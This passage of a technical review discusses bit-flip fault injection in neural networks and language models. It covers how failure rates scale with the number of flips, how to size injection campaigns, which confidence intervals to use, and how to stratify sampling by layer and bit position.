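Another of their experiments supports the idea that one bit causes most of the loss. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, they fixed the bit position and injected faults into activations while Phi processed the prompt. Faults in bit 14 lowered accuracy from 84.00% to 62.79%, a loss of 21.21 points. A random flip hits bit 14 one time in 16, so that bit alone should lower accuracy by 21.21/16, or 1.33 points. The measured loss with random positions was 1.29 points.

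The close match may be partly luck. Accuracy for the other bit positions ranged from 80.46% to 92.89%, which is almost nine points above the fault-free result. Flips are unlikely to improve a model that much, so the results for individual positions must contain a lot of noise or come from a somewhat different set of questions.

### Memory faults and computation faults

Sun and colleagues also used one-flip and two-flip faults in language models, but not in the combination needed to test the doubling rule:

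| Fault model | Where the flips go | How long they last |
|---|---|---|
| One-bit computation | One bit of a computed value | One step of generating text |
| Two-bit computation | Two bits of a computed value | One step of generating text |
| Two-bit memory | Two bits of one weight | The whole answer |

The study left out one-bit memory faults on the assumption that error correction would remove them. Its main finding is that memory faults do more harm than computation faults. But the two-bit memory faults differ from the one-bit computation faults in location, duration and how errors spread, as well as in the number of flips, so the comparison doesn't show that two flips do more harm than one.

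These other differences matter a lot. On GSM8K, memory faults distorted the text 11 to 15 times as often as computation faults did, even though the two-bit computation model flips as many bits as the memory model.

Huang and colleagues' results allow a comparison of single flips in activations and weights. On average across Phi's 13 benchmarks, one flip in an activation during prompt reading lowered accuracy by 0.85 points, from 65.54% to 64.69%. One flip in a weight lowered it by 1.57 points, nearly twice as much. So weight faults did more harm in this test even without a second flip.

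Sun and colleagues' one-bit and two-bit computation results isolate the effect of the number of flips, but in computed values rather than weights. In one GSM8K test, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the faults occurred during the reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to the fault-free level with either one or two flips. When one flip causes almost no loss, twice that loss is still too small to see.

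They also grouped failures by the higher of the two flipped positions. Bit 14 accounted for the largest share of wrong answers, and bits 14 and 15 for most of the distorted text. Some or all of the distorted outputs in the bit 15 group could come from pairs that also flip bit 14, which make up one in 15 of the pairs in that group. That would be consistent with evidence that flips of bit 15, the sign bit, are mostly harmless on their own.

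A proper test of the doubling rule would add one-bit memory faults, using the same weights, prompts and definition of failure. Two flips in a weight lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K by 13.09%, so under the rule one flip should lower it by roughly 6.5%.

### Two to five flips in separate values

An older study of image networks provides a better test of the formula for independent flips. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) introduced Ranger, which limits the values inside a network to the range seen during training. They mainly tested it with single flips, citing earlier evidence that several flips spread through a program much as one does. They then injected two to five flips into separate, randomly chosen values in two image classifiers and two networks that steer cars.

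The failure rates of the unprotected networks rose with each additional flip. The paper's text gives only averages, 47.55% for the classifiers and 58.38% for the steering networks. A classifier failed if it gave a wrong label, and a steering network failed if the error in its steering angle exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 15 to 120 degrees.

With k independent flips, the formula becomes 1 − (1−p)ᵏ. The steering networks had an average failure rate of 23.76% with one flip, so the formula predicts 41.9%, 55.7%, 66.2% and 74.2% for two, three, four and five flips. These predictions average 59.5% if each number of flips counts equally.

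| | One flip, measured | Two to five flips, predicted | Two to five flips, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 14.92% | 42.3% | 47.55% |
| Steering networks | 23.76% | 59.5% | 58.38% |

The steering result is very close to the prediction. The classifier comparison is less exact because the one-flip average covers six networks, while the multi-flip tests used only LeNet and ResNet-18. LeNet's one-flip rate was about 20%, well above the average, so accounting for it would raise the prediction.

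These flips were in computed values stored as fixed-point numbers (integers with an implied binary point), so the experiment is better evidence for the independence formula than for any particular failure rate in floating-point weights. A second flip doubles the failure rate only when failures are rare, and in this experiment they were common. For the steering networks, the formula predicts that a second flip raises the rate by a factor of only 1.76.

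With Ranger, the average multi-flip failure rate fell to 0.87% for the classifiers and 6.97% for the steering networks. The protected classifiers' rate stayed nearly constant as the number of flips rose. This fits the view that large values cause most failures, since Ranger removes them however many there are.

Vinck and colleagues increased the number of separate bit flips per input in two quantized image classifiers, injecting faults throughout the calculation, including the inputs, weights and results. Accuracy fell and then levelled off at about 10%, the score from random guessing among ten classes. The 32-bit parts were more fragile than the 8-bit parts because their highest bits usually go unused, and flipping one of those bits produces a disproportionately large number.

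### Why ordinary programs gave a different result

In ordinary software, a second flip often reduces silent data corruption. In *One Bit is (Not) Enough* (2017), Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson ran 27.3 million injections on 15 programs for tasks such as sorting words, finding edges in images and calculating shortest paths. They flipped one bit or several, up to 30, in processor registers, the small stores that hold values during a calculation. Some campaigns put all the flips in the same register, and others spread them over several registers, with up to 1,000 instructions between flips.

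A run counted as silent data corruption if the program ended normally but its output was wrong. Single flips usually caused a higher rate of silent data corruption than multiple flips, or nearly as high a rate. Multiple flips caused a higher rate in 8% of the campaigns. The journal version, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Single and Multiple Bit-Flip Errors* (Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson, 2022), reports that only about 2% of the multi-flip campaigns exceeded the single-flip rate by more than five percentage points.

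Many registers hold memory addresses. A corrupted address often points outside the memory that the program may use, so the processor raises an error and the program crashes, which is a failure but not a silent one. Each additional flip is another chance for the program to crash before it produces a wrong answer.

A simple calculation shows when this reverses the doubling rule. Suppose that one flip causes a detected error with probability d and silent corruption with probability s. If two flips act independently and any detected error stops the program, the silent rate for two flips is the chance that neither is detected minus the chance that both are harmless:

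s₂ = (1−d)² − (1−d−s)² = s(2 − 2d − s)

For a one-flip silent rate of 20%, the results are:

| Flips detected | Silent rate, one flip | Silent rate, two flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 36% |
| 25% | 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 20% | 16% |

With these numbers, a second flip lowers the silent rate if more than 40% of single flips are detected. With no detection, the formula reduces to the one for independent weight flips.

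The results across programs fit this explanation. When Sangchoolie and colleagues spread flips over several registers and corrupted values just before the program read them, many of the targets were addresses, and single flips gave the highest silent rate, or came within one percentage point of it, in 13 of the 15 programs. When they corrupted values just after the program wrote them, more of the targets were ordinary data, and single flips gave the highest rate in only about half of the programs.

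The clearest exceptions were a program that does mathematical calculations and one that computes a checksum (a short number used to detect changes in a file). They had the lowest rates of detected errors, and multiple flips raised the mathematical program's rate of silent errors by as much as 17 percentage points.

Weights are more like the data in those two programs than like addresses, because a weight doesn't determine where the processor reads or which instruction it runs next. The network multiplies by whatever number a flip produces and continues. Sangchoolie and colleagues also excluded memory faults from their experiments, reasoning that error correction handles them, so their results don't cover stored weights.

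Faults in a language model's GPU instructions fall between the two cases. Chai and colleagues found that 18% to 30% of them ended in a detected error. At those detection rates, the formula predicts that a second independent flip would multiply a low silent rate by about 1.4 to 1.6.

For weights, the main detectable outcome of a flip is an infinity or NaN, if the software checks for them. On ViT-Tiny, 0.59% of single flips produced one, and another 2.34% caused failures without producing one. With these rates, the formula gives a silent failure rate of 4.60% for two flips in separate weights, 1.96 times the rate for one flip.

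## Computing the number of injections

The number of injections a campaign needs depends mainly on the acceptable margin of error and the confidence level. The standard formula works well for a network's overall failure rate but badly for rates near zero, which are common in fault injection because most flips are harmless.

### From the variance of a proportion to a sample size

Score each injection 1 if the network fails and 0 if it doesn't. A uniformly drawn fault scores 1 with probability p, and the variance of the score (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1−p). The estimate p̂ is the average of n independent scores, and averaging divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between p̂ and the true rate:

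standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

When n is large, p̂ has an approximately normal (bell-shaped) distribution. It then falls within 1.96 standard errors of p in 95% of campaigns and within 2.576 in 99%. These multipliers are the values of z, so the margin of error is e = z√(p(1−p)/n). Solving for n gives:

n₀ = z²p(1−p)/e²

Here e is a fraction, so one percentage point is 0.01. In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) injected as many flips as their computing resources allowed, then used this version, known as Cochran's formula, to calculate the resulting margin. For the image classifier ResNet-50, 21,694 injections per image class in the weights gave a margin of 0.87 points at 99% confidence, and 4,172 in the biases (the offsets that a layer adds to its results) gave a margin of 1.99 points.

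Cochran's formula assumes an unlimited supply of faults. If a campaign never repeats a fault, each injection also shrinks the part of the population that remains unknown, and a campaign that tests all N faults has no sampling error at all. The finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying the variance by (N−n)/(N−1), which is 1 for a single injection and 0 when n equals N:

e² = z² · [p(1−p)/n] · [(N−n)/(N−1)]

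Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain n gives the standard formula:

n = N / (1 + e²(N−1)/(z²p(1−p)))

Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues introduced this calculation to fault injection in *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009). They exaggerated slightly when they complained that published articles never quantified the confidence in their results, since Cukier, Powell and Arlat had already worked with confidence limits in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (1999).

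Ruospo and colleagues applied the formula to the weights of neural networks. Their derivation mistakenly uses np(1−p), the variance of the number of failures, instead of the variance of a single score. If carried through, this error would make n cancel out, but their final formula is correct.

They also warn that the formula requires every trial to have the same probability of failure, although some bits do far more damage than others. The formula still works for estimating the rate for a whole network, because every random draw has the same chance p of picking a harmful fault. Ranking layers or bits requires a separate sample for each one, not the same injections. Trials must also be independent, so 1,000 images run with the same fault don't count as 1,000 injections.

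### Why p = 0.5 is the safe choice

The formula requires a value for p, which is exactly what the campaign is supposed to find out. Fortunately, p(1−p) has a maximum:

p(1−p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)²

The right-hand side is largest when p is 0.5. A sample size calculated with p = 0.5 is therefore sufficient whatever the true rate turns out to be. For ViT-Tiny's 5,526,346 FP32 weights, the formula gives these numbers, rounded up:

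| Margin | Confidence | One flip | Two flips, same weight | Two flips anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 95% | 385 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 points | 99% | 664 | 664 | 664 |
| 1 point | 95% | 9,604 | 9,604 | 9,604 |
| 1 point | 99% | 16,588 | 16,590 | 16,590 |
| 0.1 points | 95% | 955,213 | 960,064 | 960,400 |
| 0.1 points | 99% | 1,643,527 | 1,657,941 | 1,658,944 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many injections, and making it ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only 73% more.

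The choice between one flip and two has almost no effect on the number of injections needed. ViT-Tiny has about 88 million times as many pairs of bits as single bits, yet the difference in injections never reaches 1%. More generally, Ruospo and colleagues note that the only part of the method that changes with the fault model is N, the number of possible faults. Their figures also show that N has little effect. For a margin of 1 percentage point at 99% confidence, ResNet-20 needs 16,625 injections, and MobileNetV2, with eight times as many possible faults, needs 16,639.

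Published sample sizes for these settings differ slightly, mostly because of rounding. Ruospo and colleagues round z up to 2.58, which adds about 50 injections. Bhaduri and colleagues made 16,538 injections, 48 too few, because they counted weights instead of bits as the population.

### When the population size matters

The correction matters when the uncorrected sample would be a large share of the population. For a margin of 1 point at 95% confidence, a population of one million faults needs 9,513 injections instead of 9,604, a saving of 1%. A population of 10,000 needs 4,900, about half the uncorrected number. Populations this small occur in networks, for example the faults in one bit position of one small layer.

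A very narrow margin can have the same effect. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2025), in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of 50,000 faults, a margin of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence. Without the correction, the formula would require about 1.66 million injections, 33 times the number of faults. With the correction, it requires 48,542, or 97% of the population. It's then simpler to test every fault, which also eliminates sampling error.

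Assuming p = 0.5 can make the sample larger than necessary. In this example, a sample of 28,430 would give the same margin of error if the true failure rate were 1%.

### Saving injections with a better guess

Bhaduri and colleagues planned for a margin of 1 percentage point and achieved 0.34, because the failure rate they measured, 2.93%, is far from 50%. If they had known this rate in advance, they could have planned about 1,890 injections for the 1-point margin, which would have taken a little over 5 hours of computing at their speed instead of 46.6.

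Assuming too low a rate leads to too few injections. At an assumed rate of 1%, the calculation gives 381 injections for a 1-point margin at 95% confidence. If the true rate is 5%, the actual margin will be about 2.2 points. It is safer to use the highest plausible rate. If experience with similar networks makes a rate above 10% very unlikely, using p = 0.1 requires 3,458 injections, about a third of the number for p = 0.5.

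With realistic guesses for p, the fault model affects the sample size through p rather than N. If one flip causes a failure 2.93% of the time and two flips 5.77%, as the doubling rule predicts, a margin of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence requires 1,093 one-flip injections and 2,089 two-flip injections.

Another option is to obtain the guess from the campaign itself. Ruospo and colleagues begin with p = 0.5 and a wide margin, then put the measured rate back into the formula to decide how many more faults to inject. In their worked example on ResNet-20, the first 670 injections gave a failure rate of 1.32% ± 1.14 points at 99% confidence. Another 206 brought this to 1.28% ± 0.98, within the target of 1 point. Testing every fault had given 1.16%. (Those are stuck-at faults, so the equivalent rate for bit flips is 2.32%.)

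Over ten repetitions, the method used an average of 980 injections to reach a 1-point margin, compared with 16,625 for the one-step calculation. For a 0.1-point margin, it used 69,959 instead of 1,517,100. Most of the savings come from replacing p = 0.5 with a realistic rate, so a good initial guess would save about as much.

Ruospo and colleagues list a fixed number of trials among the conditions for the formula, but their method uses the results to determine when to stop. If a campaign happens to produce few failures, the calculated margin is too small and the campaign stops too early. This hardly matters when the failure rate is around 1%, but if the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 51% chance that the first 670 injections contain no failure. The calculated margin would then be zero, and the campaign would stop with a reported failure rate of 0% ± 0.

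A simple remedy is to use the first batch only for planning, then calculate the final rate only from a second batch of fixed size. In the ResNet-20 example, this would waste 670 injections but still need less than a tenth of the one-step number.

### Relative margins for rare failures

A margin of 1 percentage point is tight for a failure rate of 30% but nearly useless for a rate of 0.1%, because it allows anything from zero to 1.1%, eleven times the estimate. Ruospo and colleagues make the same objection to the common 5-point margin, which turns an estimate of 0.16% into a range from 0 to 5.16%.

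When the true failure rate is low, a campaign planned with p = 0.5 has a smaller margin of error than planned. If the true rate is 0.1%, the 9,604 injections planned for a 1-point margin will produce about ten failures and an actual margin of about 0.063 percentage points, which is still 63% of the rate being measured. Using p = 0.001 in the formula is much worse. It gives only 39 injections, and 96% of such campaigns would produce no failures.

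For rare failures, it makes more sense to fix the margin as a fraction of the rate. If r is the relative margin, then e = r·p. Substituting this into Cochran's formula gives:

n = z²(1−p)/(r²p)

At 95% confidence, the formula gives:

| Failure rate | Injections for ±20% of the rate | Injections for ±10% of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 |
| 2.9% | 3,216 | 12,863 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,032 |
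| 0.1% | 95,944 | 383,776 |
| 0.01% | 960,304 | 3,841,216 |

Now p = 0.5 is no longer a safe choice, because rarer failures require more injections. The cautious guess is the lowest plausible rate.

When p is small, the expected number of failures, n·p, is close to z²/r², so the precision depends on the number of failures. A relative margin of 10% at 95% confidence requires about 384 failures, however many injections it takes to find them. The relative margin of a finished campaign is roughly z divided by the square root of its number of failures. For the 485 failures on ViT-Tiny at 99% confidence, this gives 11.7%, close to the published margin of 0.34 percentage points on a failure rate of 2.93%.

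The two-flip model needs fewer injections than the one-flip model to reach the same relative margin. A relative margin of 10% takes about 12,700 one-flip injections at a rate of 2.93%, but only about 6,300 two-flip injections at a rate of 5.77%.

The last rows of the table require more injections than many researchers have time to run. Bhaduri and colleagues took 1.9 seconds per injection on ViT-Small and ten seconds on ViT-Tiny. 383,776 injections would take more than eight days at the first speed and 44 days at the second. A researcher who only needs to know that the rate is below some limit needs far fewer injections.

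### How the normal interval fails

The usual way to report a result is the Wald interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), which replaces the unknown p in the standard error with the estimate p̂. If no injection causes a failure, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, and the interval is the single point 0%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) gives this as a reason to avoid the Wald interval, since it implies certainty merely because no failure occurred. With one failure in 100 injections, the 95% interval runs from −0.95% to 2.95%, which includes impossible negative failure rates.

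The interval can also fail in campaigns that look large enough. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that when the true rate is 0.5%, the nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% with 592.

One extra trial makes such a difference because failures come in whole numbers. About 15% of campaigns of this size have exactly one failure. For these campaigns, the upper limit of the interval falls from 0.5006% with 591 trials, just above the true rate, to 0.4997% with 592, just below it, so all their intervals stop including the true rate at once. Coverage later recovers, then drops again to 85.2% at 954 trials.

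Textbooks often allow the normal interval if there are at least 5 observed failures (n·p̂ ≥ 5) and at least 5 non-failures. Bhaduri and colleagues cite this rule, and their 485 failures easily satisfy it, but two of their twelve blocks only just do, with 5 failures in 280 tests. Brown and colleagues show that even when the expected number of failures is at least 5, the true confidence of a 95% interval can fall to 87.5%. Requiring at least 10 expected failures raises this to 92.6%.

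*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper about testing language models, warns against normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points. That threshold is too low for fault injection, since 592 trials were not enough in the example above. The number of failures is a better guide to whether the approximation is reliable than the number of injections.

### The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

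The Wilson interval fixes the main fault of the normal interval by not trusting p̂ to supply the standard error. It asks which values of p are compatible with the result, and calculates the standard error separately for each candidate p. The limits are the values at which p̂ is exactly z standard errors away:

(p̂ − p)² = z²p(1−p)/n

This is a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

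The interval is centred on the failure rate the campaign would have had with z²/2 more failures and z²/2 more harmless injections, or about two of each at 95% confidence. For 5 failures in 280 injections, this moves the centre from 1.79% to 2.44%. With no failures, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), which is never zero.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, avoids the normal approximation altogether. If k injections out of n cause a failure, and α is 1 minus the confidence level:

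- The lower limit is the failure rate at which k or more failures would have a probability of α/2.
- The upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of α/2.

Software can compute both limits as quantiles of the beta distribution. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) gives the lower limit as the α/2 quantile of Beta(k, n−k+1) and the upper limit as the 1−α/2 quantile of Beta(k+1, n−k). The lower limit is 0 if k = 0, and the upper limit is 1 if k = n.

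Here are the 95% intervals for four results from the ViT campaigns: one of the least vulnerable blocks of ViT-Tiny, its sign bits, its mantissa bits and the mantissa bits of ViT-Small.

| Failures | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 280 | 0.23% to 3.34% | 0.77% to 4.11% | 0.58% to 4.12% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43.4% | 0% to 52.2% |
| 0 of 115 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.23% | 0% to 3.16% |
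| 0 of 4,600 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.083% | 0% to 0.080% |

For the block with 5 failures, the normal interval is too low at both ends. The error at the upper end is more serious in a safety study because it makes the block look more reliable than the data support.

Statisticians disagree about which replacement is best. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because it is wider than necessary and often contains the true rate more frequently than its stated confidence level requires. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* prefers it when counts are close to zero because it is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least as often as stated. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) simulated the alternatives and found the extra width to be a modest drawback. In the simulations, the Wilson interval's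 true confidence was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, though it fell to 89% in an extreme case with 11 trials.

The disagreement has few practical consequences for fault injection. With 5 failures in 280 injections, the upper limits differ by about 0.01 percentage points. The Wilson interval is weaker at very low failure rates. Brown and colleagues found that the true confidence of a 95% interval can drop to 83.8% when the true rate is just below 0.18/n, where n is the number of injections. At that rate, about one campaign in six sees a failure by chance, and its interval starts slightly above the true rate. This error overstates the danger, which is usually better than understating it.

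The Wilson interval is a sensible default for reporting failure rates, especially when there are few failures. The Clopper–Pearson interval is better when the upper limit has to support a safety requirement, because its confidence never falls below the stated level. With several hundred failures, the normal interval is good enough. For ViT-Tiny's 485 failures in 16,538 injections, the 99% normal interval is 2.60% to 3.27%, and the 99% Wilson interval is 2.61% to 3.29%.

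Brown and colleagues recommend a fourth method, the Agresti–Coull interval, for samples of 40 or more because it is easy to remember. It adds the same two failures and two harmless injections as the Wilson interval, then applies the normal formula. It works poorly for rates near zero. For example, 0 failures in 4,600 injections gives a range from −0.02% to 0.10%, although a failure rate can't be negative.

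All these intervals assume that the campaign samples only a small part of the population. They are wider than necessary if the campaign tests a large share of the possible faults.

### Planning for zero failures

Suppose that a requirement sets a maximum failure rate p₀, and a campaign of n injections finds no failures. If the true rate were p₀, the probability of this result would be (1−p₀)ⁿ. When that probability is α or less, the campaign has ruled out p₀ and every higher rate at a confidence level of 1−α. Solving for n gives:

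n = ln(α)/ln(1−p₀)

| Failure rate to rule out | Injections at 95% | Injections at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 injections without a failure, while measuring a rate of 0.1% to plus or minus 10% of its value takes about 384,000.

Doctors use a shortcut for the same calculation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n operations without that complication, the upper 95% limit on its risk is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. The 3 comes from −ln(0.05) ≈ 2.996. After only 5 operations, the shortcut gives 60% instead of the correct 45%.

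These are one-sided limits, which put the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. The Clopper–Pearson limits in the earlier table are slightly higher because they come from a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% at each end. The two-sided shortcut for zero failures is 3.7/n. Either type of limit is acceptable, but a report should state which one it uses.

Networks that meet the failure-rate limit often fail a zero-failure plan. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 2,995 injections is only 22%. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 injections to rule out a rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence. Researchers must choose between the plans in advance, because the test no longer has the stated confidence if they extend the campaign only after seeing a failure.

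### What the zeros in the ViT campaigns establish

Bhaduri and colleagues tested the sign bit and each mantissa bit of ViT-Tiny only five times, because the formula gives n = 5 for an assumed failure rate of 0.1% and a margin of error of 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. This reasoning is circular, because five injections are enough only if the bits are as harmless as the researchers assumed. The normal approximation behind the formula is also invalid when the expected number of failures is 0.005. Bhaduri and colleagues advise caution about these results.

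The zero-failure rule gives an upper limit on each group's failure rate. The last column multiplies that limit by the group's share of the 32 bit positions, which gives the most the group could add to the network's overall failure rate.

| Bits | Failures | Upper limit (one-sided, 95%) | Most it could add to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, sign | 0 of 5 | 45.1% | 1.41 points |
| ViT-Tiny, mantissa | 0 of 115 | 2.57% | 1.85 points |
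| ViT-Small, sign | 0 of 200 | 1.49% | 0.05 points |
| ViT-Small, mantissa | 0 of 4,600 | 0.065% | 0.05 points |

The five sign-bit tests on ViT-Tiny establish almost nothing about how often sign flips cause failures. Even if one flip in five caused a failure, there would be a 33% chance of seeing no failures in five tests.

The 115 mantissa tests are only a little better, because they can't rule out that mantissa flips cause well over half of the network's 2.93% failure rate. The network-wide campaign is stronger evidence against this. Its upper limit on the failure rate was 3.27%, and bit 30 alone accounts for about 2.73 points, which leaves roughly half a point for the other 31 positions together.

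On ViT-Small, the 4,600 tests show that mantissa flips as a whole contribute very little, but the limit applies only to the average over the 23 positions. The tests were spread evenly, 200 to each position, so the limit for the top mantissa bit alone is 1.49%. Ruling out a rate of 1% would have taken 299 tests at one position.

The researchers counted a mantissa flip as a failure only if accuracy fell by more than a set tolerance, so even 4,600 injections without a failure are compatible with frequent small losses. The limits also apply only to the network tested. The ViT-Small result makes it more plausible that mantissa flips are harmless in ViT-Tiny, because the number format is the same and the weights are probably similar in size, but that argument relies on how floating-point numbers work, not on the sample.

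## Estimating rates for each layer and bit position

Engineers who can protect only part of a network's memory need to know which layers and bit positions cause the most failures. A campaign planned to estimate the network's overall failure rate usually makes too few injections in each layer and bit position to identify the worst ones.

### Why a network-wide sample can't rank layers

For ResNet-20, the sample-size formula gives 16,625 injections for a margin of error of 1 percentage point at 99% confidence. Ruospo and colleagues calculated how a uniform draw would distribute these injections across the layers. The first layer has 432 of the network's 268,346 weights, so it would receive about 27 injections. With p = 0.5, the margin of error for that layer would be about 25 percentage points.

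If the first layer failed at the network's average rate of 1.16%, there would be a 73% chance of seeing no failures in 27 injections. The 99% Clopper–Pearson interval for zero failures runs from 0% to 17.8%, so the layer could be the safest in the network or the most dangerous. Rates for each bit position within a layer are even harder to estimate, because ResNet-20 has 640 combinations of layer and bit position, and those in the first layer receive less than one injection each on average.

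A margin of 1 point for the first layer requires 10,389 injections in that layer. A uniform sample would need about 6.5 million injections across the network to place that many there. Sampling each layer separately needs far fewer injections. Statisticians call each separately sampled part a stratum.

### Four ways to divide the injections

In their 2023 paper, Ruospo and colleagues compare four designs, all with a target margin of 1 point at 99% confidence:

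| Design | Where the formula applies | ResNet-20 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-wise | Once, to all faults | 16,625 | 16,639 |
| Layer-wise | To each layer | 307,650 | 838,988 |
| Data-unaware | To each bit position in each layer, with p = 0.5 | 4,885,760 | 14,894,400 |
| Data-aware | To each bit position in each layer, with a guessed p | 207,837 | 778,951 |
| Exhaustive | Nowhere, since it tests every fault | 17,174,144 | 141,029,376 |

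These counts are for stuck-at faults, and each stored bit has two. The data-unaware design tests 95% of those faults in the first layer of ResNet-20. A bit-flip campaign could test all 13,824 possible flips in that layer, which would take about 43 minutes at the speed of the exhaustive campaign.

Two flips in the same FP32 weight can hit any of 496 pairs of bit positions, compared with 32 positions for a single flip. Estimating a separate rate for every pair in every layer therefore takes 15.5 times as many injections as estimating one for every position. Two strata per layer, one for pairs that include the top exponent bit and one for all other pairs, capture most of the difference in rates between pairs.

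The data-aware design saves injections by guessing p from the weights themselves. For each bit position i, software flips that bit in every weight and measures how far the value moves on average:

D(i) = f₀(i)·D₀→₁(i) + f₁(i)·D₁→₀(i)

Here f₀ and f₁ are the shares of weights in which the bit is 0 and 1, and the other two terms are the average changes when it flips in each direction. The distances are then rescaled to lie between 0 and 0.5:

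p(i) = 0.5 × (D(i) − D_min)/(D_max − D_min)

The rescaling excludes extreme distances, which are set to p = 0.5. The calculation needs no injections. It assumes only that a bigger change in a weight is more likely to cause a failure.

The guesses concentrate the campaign on very few bits. In each of the five largest layers of ResNet-20, 13,577 of the 16,563 injections go to a single bit position with p = 0.5, which leaves an average of 96 for each of the other 31 positions.

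A ceiling of 0.5 suits stuck-at faults because half of them change nothing. In ResNet-20, the overall rate of 1.16% is the average over 32 bit positions, so the rate for bit 30 can be at most 32 times that, or 37%. For bit flips the limit doubles to 74%, and the two vision transformers reached about 87%. Planning with p = 0.5 is still safe at a rate of 87%, but it takes more than twice as many injections as planning with p = 0.87.

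Ruospo and colleagues checked the designs against the results of testing every fault. In ResNet-20, the average margin of error per layer was 1.57 points for the network-wise design, 0.19 for layer-wise, 0.06 for data-unaware and 0.08 for data-aware. They consider the data-aware design the best compromise because it used a third fewer injections than the layer-wise design and had a smaller margin of error.

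For MobileNetV2, the paper reports an average layer-wise margin of error of 0.01 percentage points, which is hard to accept. With 838,988 injections over 54 layers and a failure rate near the network's 1.11%, the margin should be about 0.2 points.

### Do unequal faults invalidate the formula?

Ruospo and colleagues attribute the network-wise design's problems to both small samples and the unequal chances of failure mentioned earlier. They illustrate the second cause with a textbook example in which police check whether drivers are wearing seat belts. If drivers under 20 and drivers in their fifties wear seat belts at different rates, they argue, the formula's assumptions no longer hold.

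They do accept the formula for the overall rate of a network treated as a black box. *DeepVigor+* (Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues, 2024) goes further and cites that work as evidence that the formula gives inaccurate results when applied to an entire network.

Once the test inputs and the definition of failure are fixed, each fault either causes a failure or doesn't. The only randomness is in which faults are drawn, so the argument is wrong about where the randomness comes from. Similarly, a random sample of drivers can be used to estimate the share of all drivers not wearing seat belts, whatever their ages.

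*Stratified Sampling Examples* (Junker, 2012) gives an example with three urns of 100 balls each, in which 10%, 50% and 90% of the balls are yellow. A simple random sample of 30 balls from the combined urns estimates the overall share of yellow balls with a margin of error of 17.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Taking ten balls from each urn reduces the margin to 13.6 points. Sampling each urn separately is therefore worthwhile when the urns differ, but the simple random sample is still valid.

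The formula also works for one layer within a network-wide sample. The 27 injections that land in the first layer are a random sample of that layer's faults, so their margin of error is about 25 percentage points.

Bires and colleagues found that flips of the same bit in the same layer can have very different effects, depending on the stored value, so dividing faults by layer and bit position doesn't make them equal. Yet the data-unaware samples, which ignore stored values, came close to the exhaustive results, which suggests that unequal faults don't invalidate the formula. Ruospo and colleagues' advice to sample each layer separately is still sound, because each layer's estimate needs a large enough sample.

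### Combining strata and choosing their sizes

Separate samples can also give a more precise overall rate. The estimate and its margin come from the size-weighted formulas given earlier for tensors. The simplest way to divide n injections is in proportion to the strata's sizes. Neyman allocation instead minimises the margin for a fixed total. Zuev (2013), in *Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation*, gives the rule:

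nₕ = n · aₕσₕ / Σ aⱼσⱼ, where σₕ = √(pₕ(1−pₕ))

Here nₕ is the number of injections in stratum h, aₕ is the stratum's share of all possible faults, and pₕ is its failure rate. The sum runs over all strata. A stratum gets more injections if it is large or if its outcomes are mixed. If nearly all or almost none of the faults in a stratum cause failures, a few injections are enough to estimate its rate.

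Suppose that a network's single-bit faults form three strata, with failure rates similar to those in the vision transformers. A campaign of 1,000 injections would be divided like this:

| Stratum | Share of faults | Failure rate | σ | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 30 | 1/32 | 87% | 0.336 | 31 | 264 |
| Bits 23–29 | 7/32 | 1% | 0.099 | 219 | 547 |
| Sign and mantissa | 24/32 | 0.01% | 0.010 | 750 | 189 |

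The overall failure rate is 2.95%. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is 1.05 percentage points for a simple random sample, 0.47 for proportional allocation and 0.25 for Neyman allocation. A simple random sample would need about 18,000 injections to reach a margin of 0.25 points.

Most of this gain comes from a property of the variance:

p(1−p) = Σ aₕ·pₕ(1−pₕ) + Σ aₕ·(pₕ−p)²

The first sum is the variation within the strata, and the second is the variation between them. Both contribute to the variance of an estimate from a simple random sample, while proportional allocation removes the second. In the example, the second sum is 80% of the total because bit 30 differs so much from the other bits.

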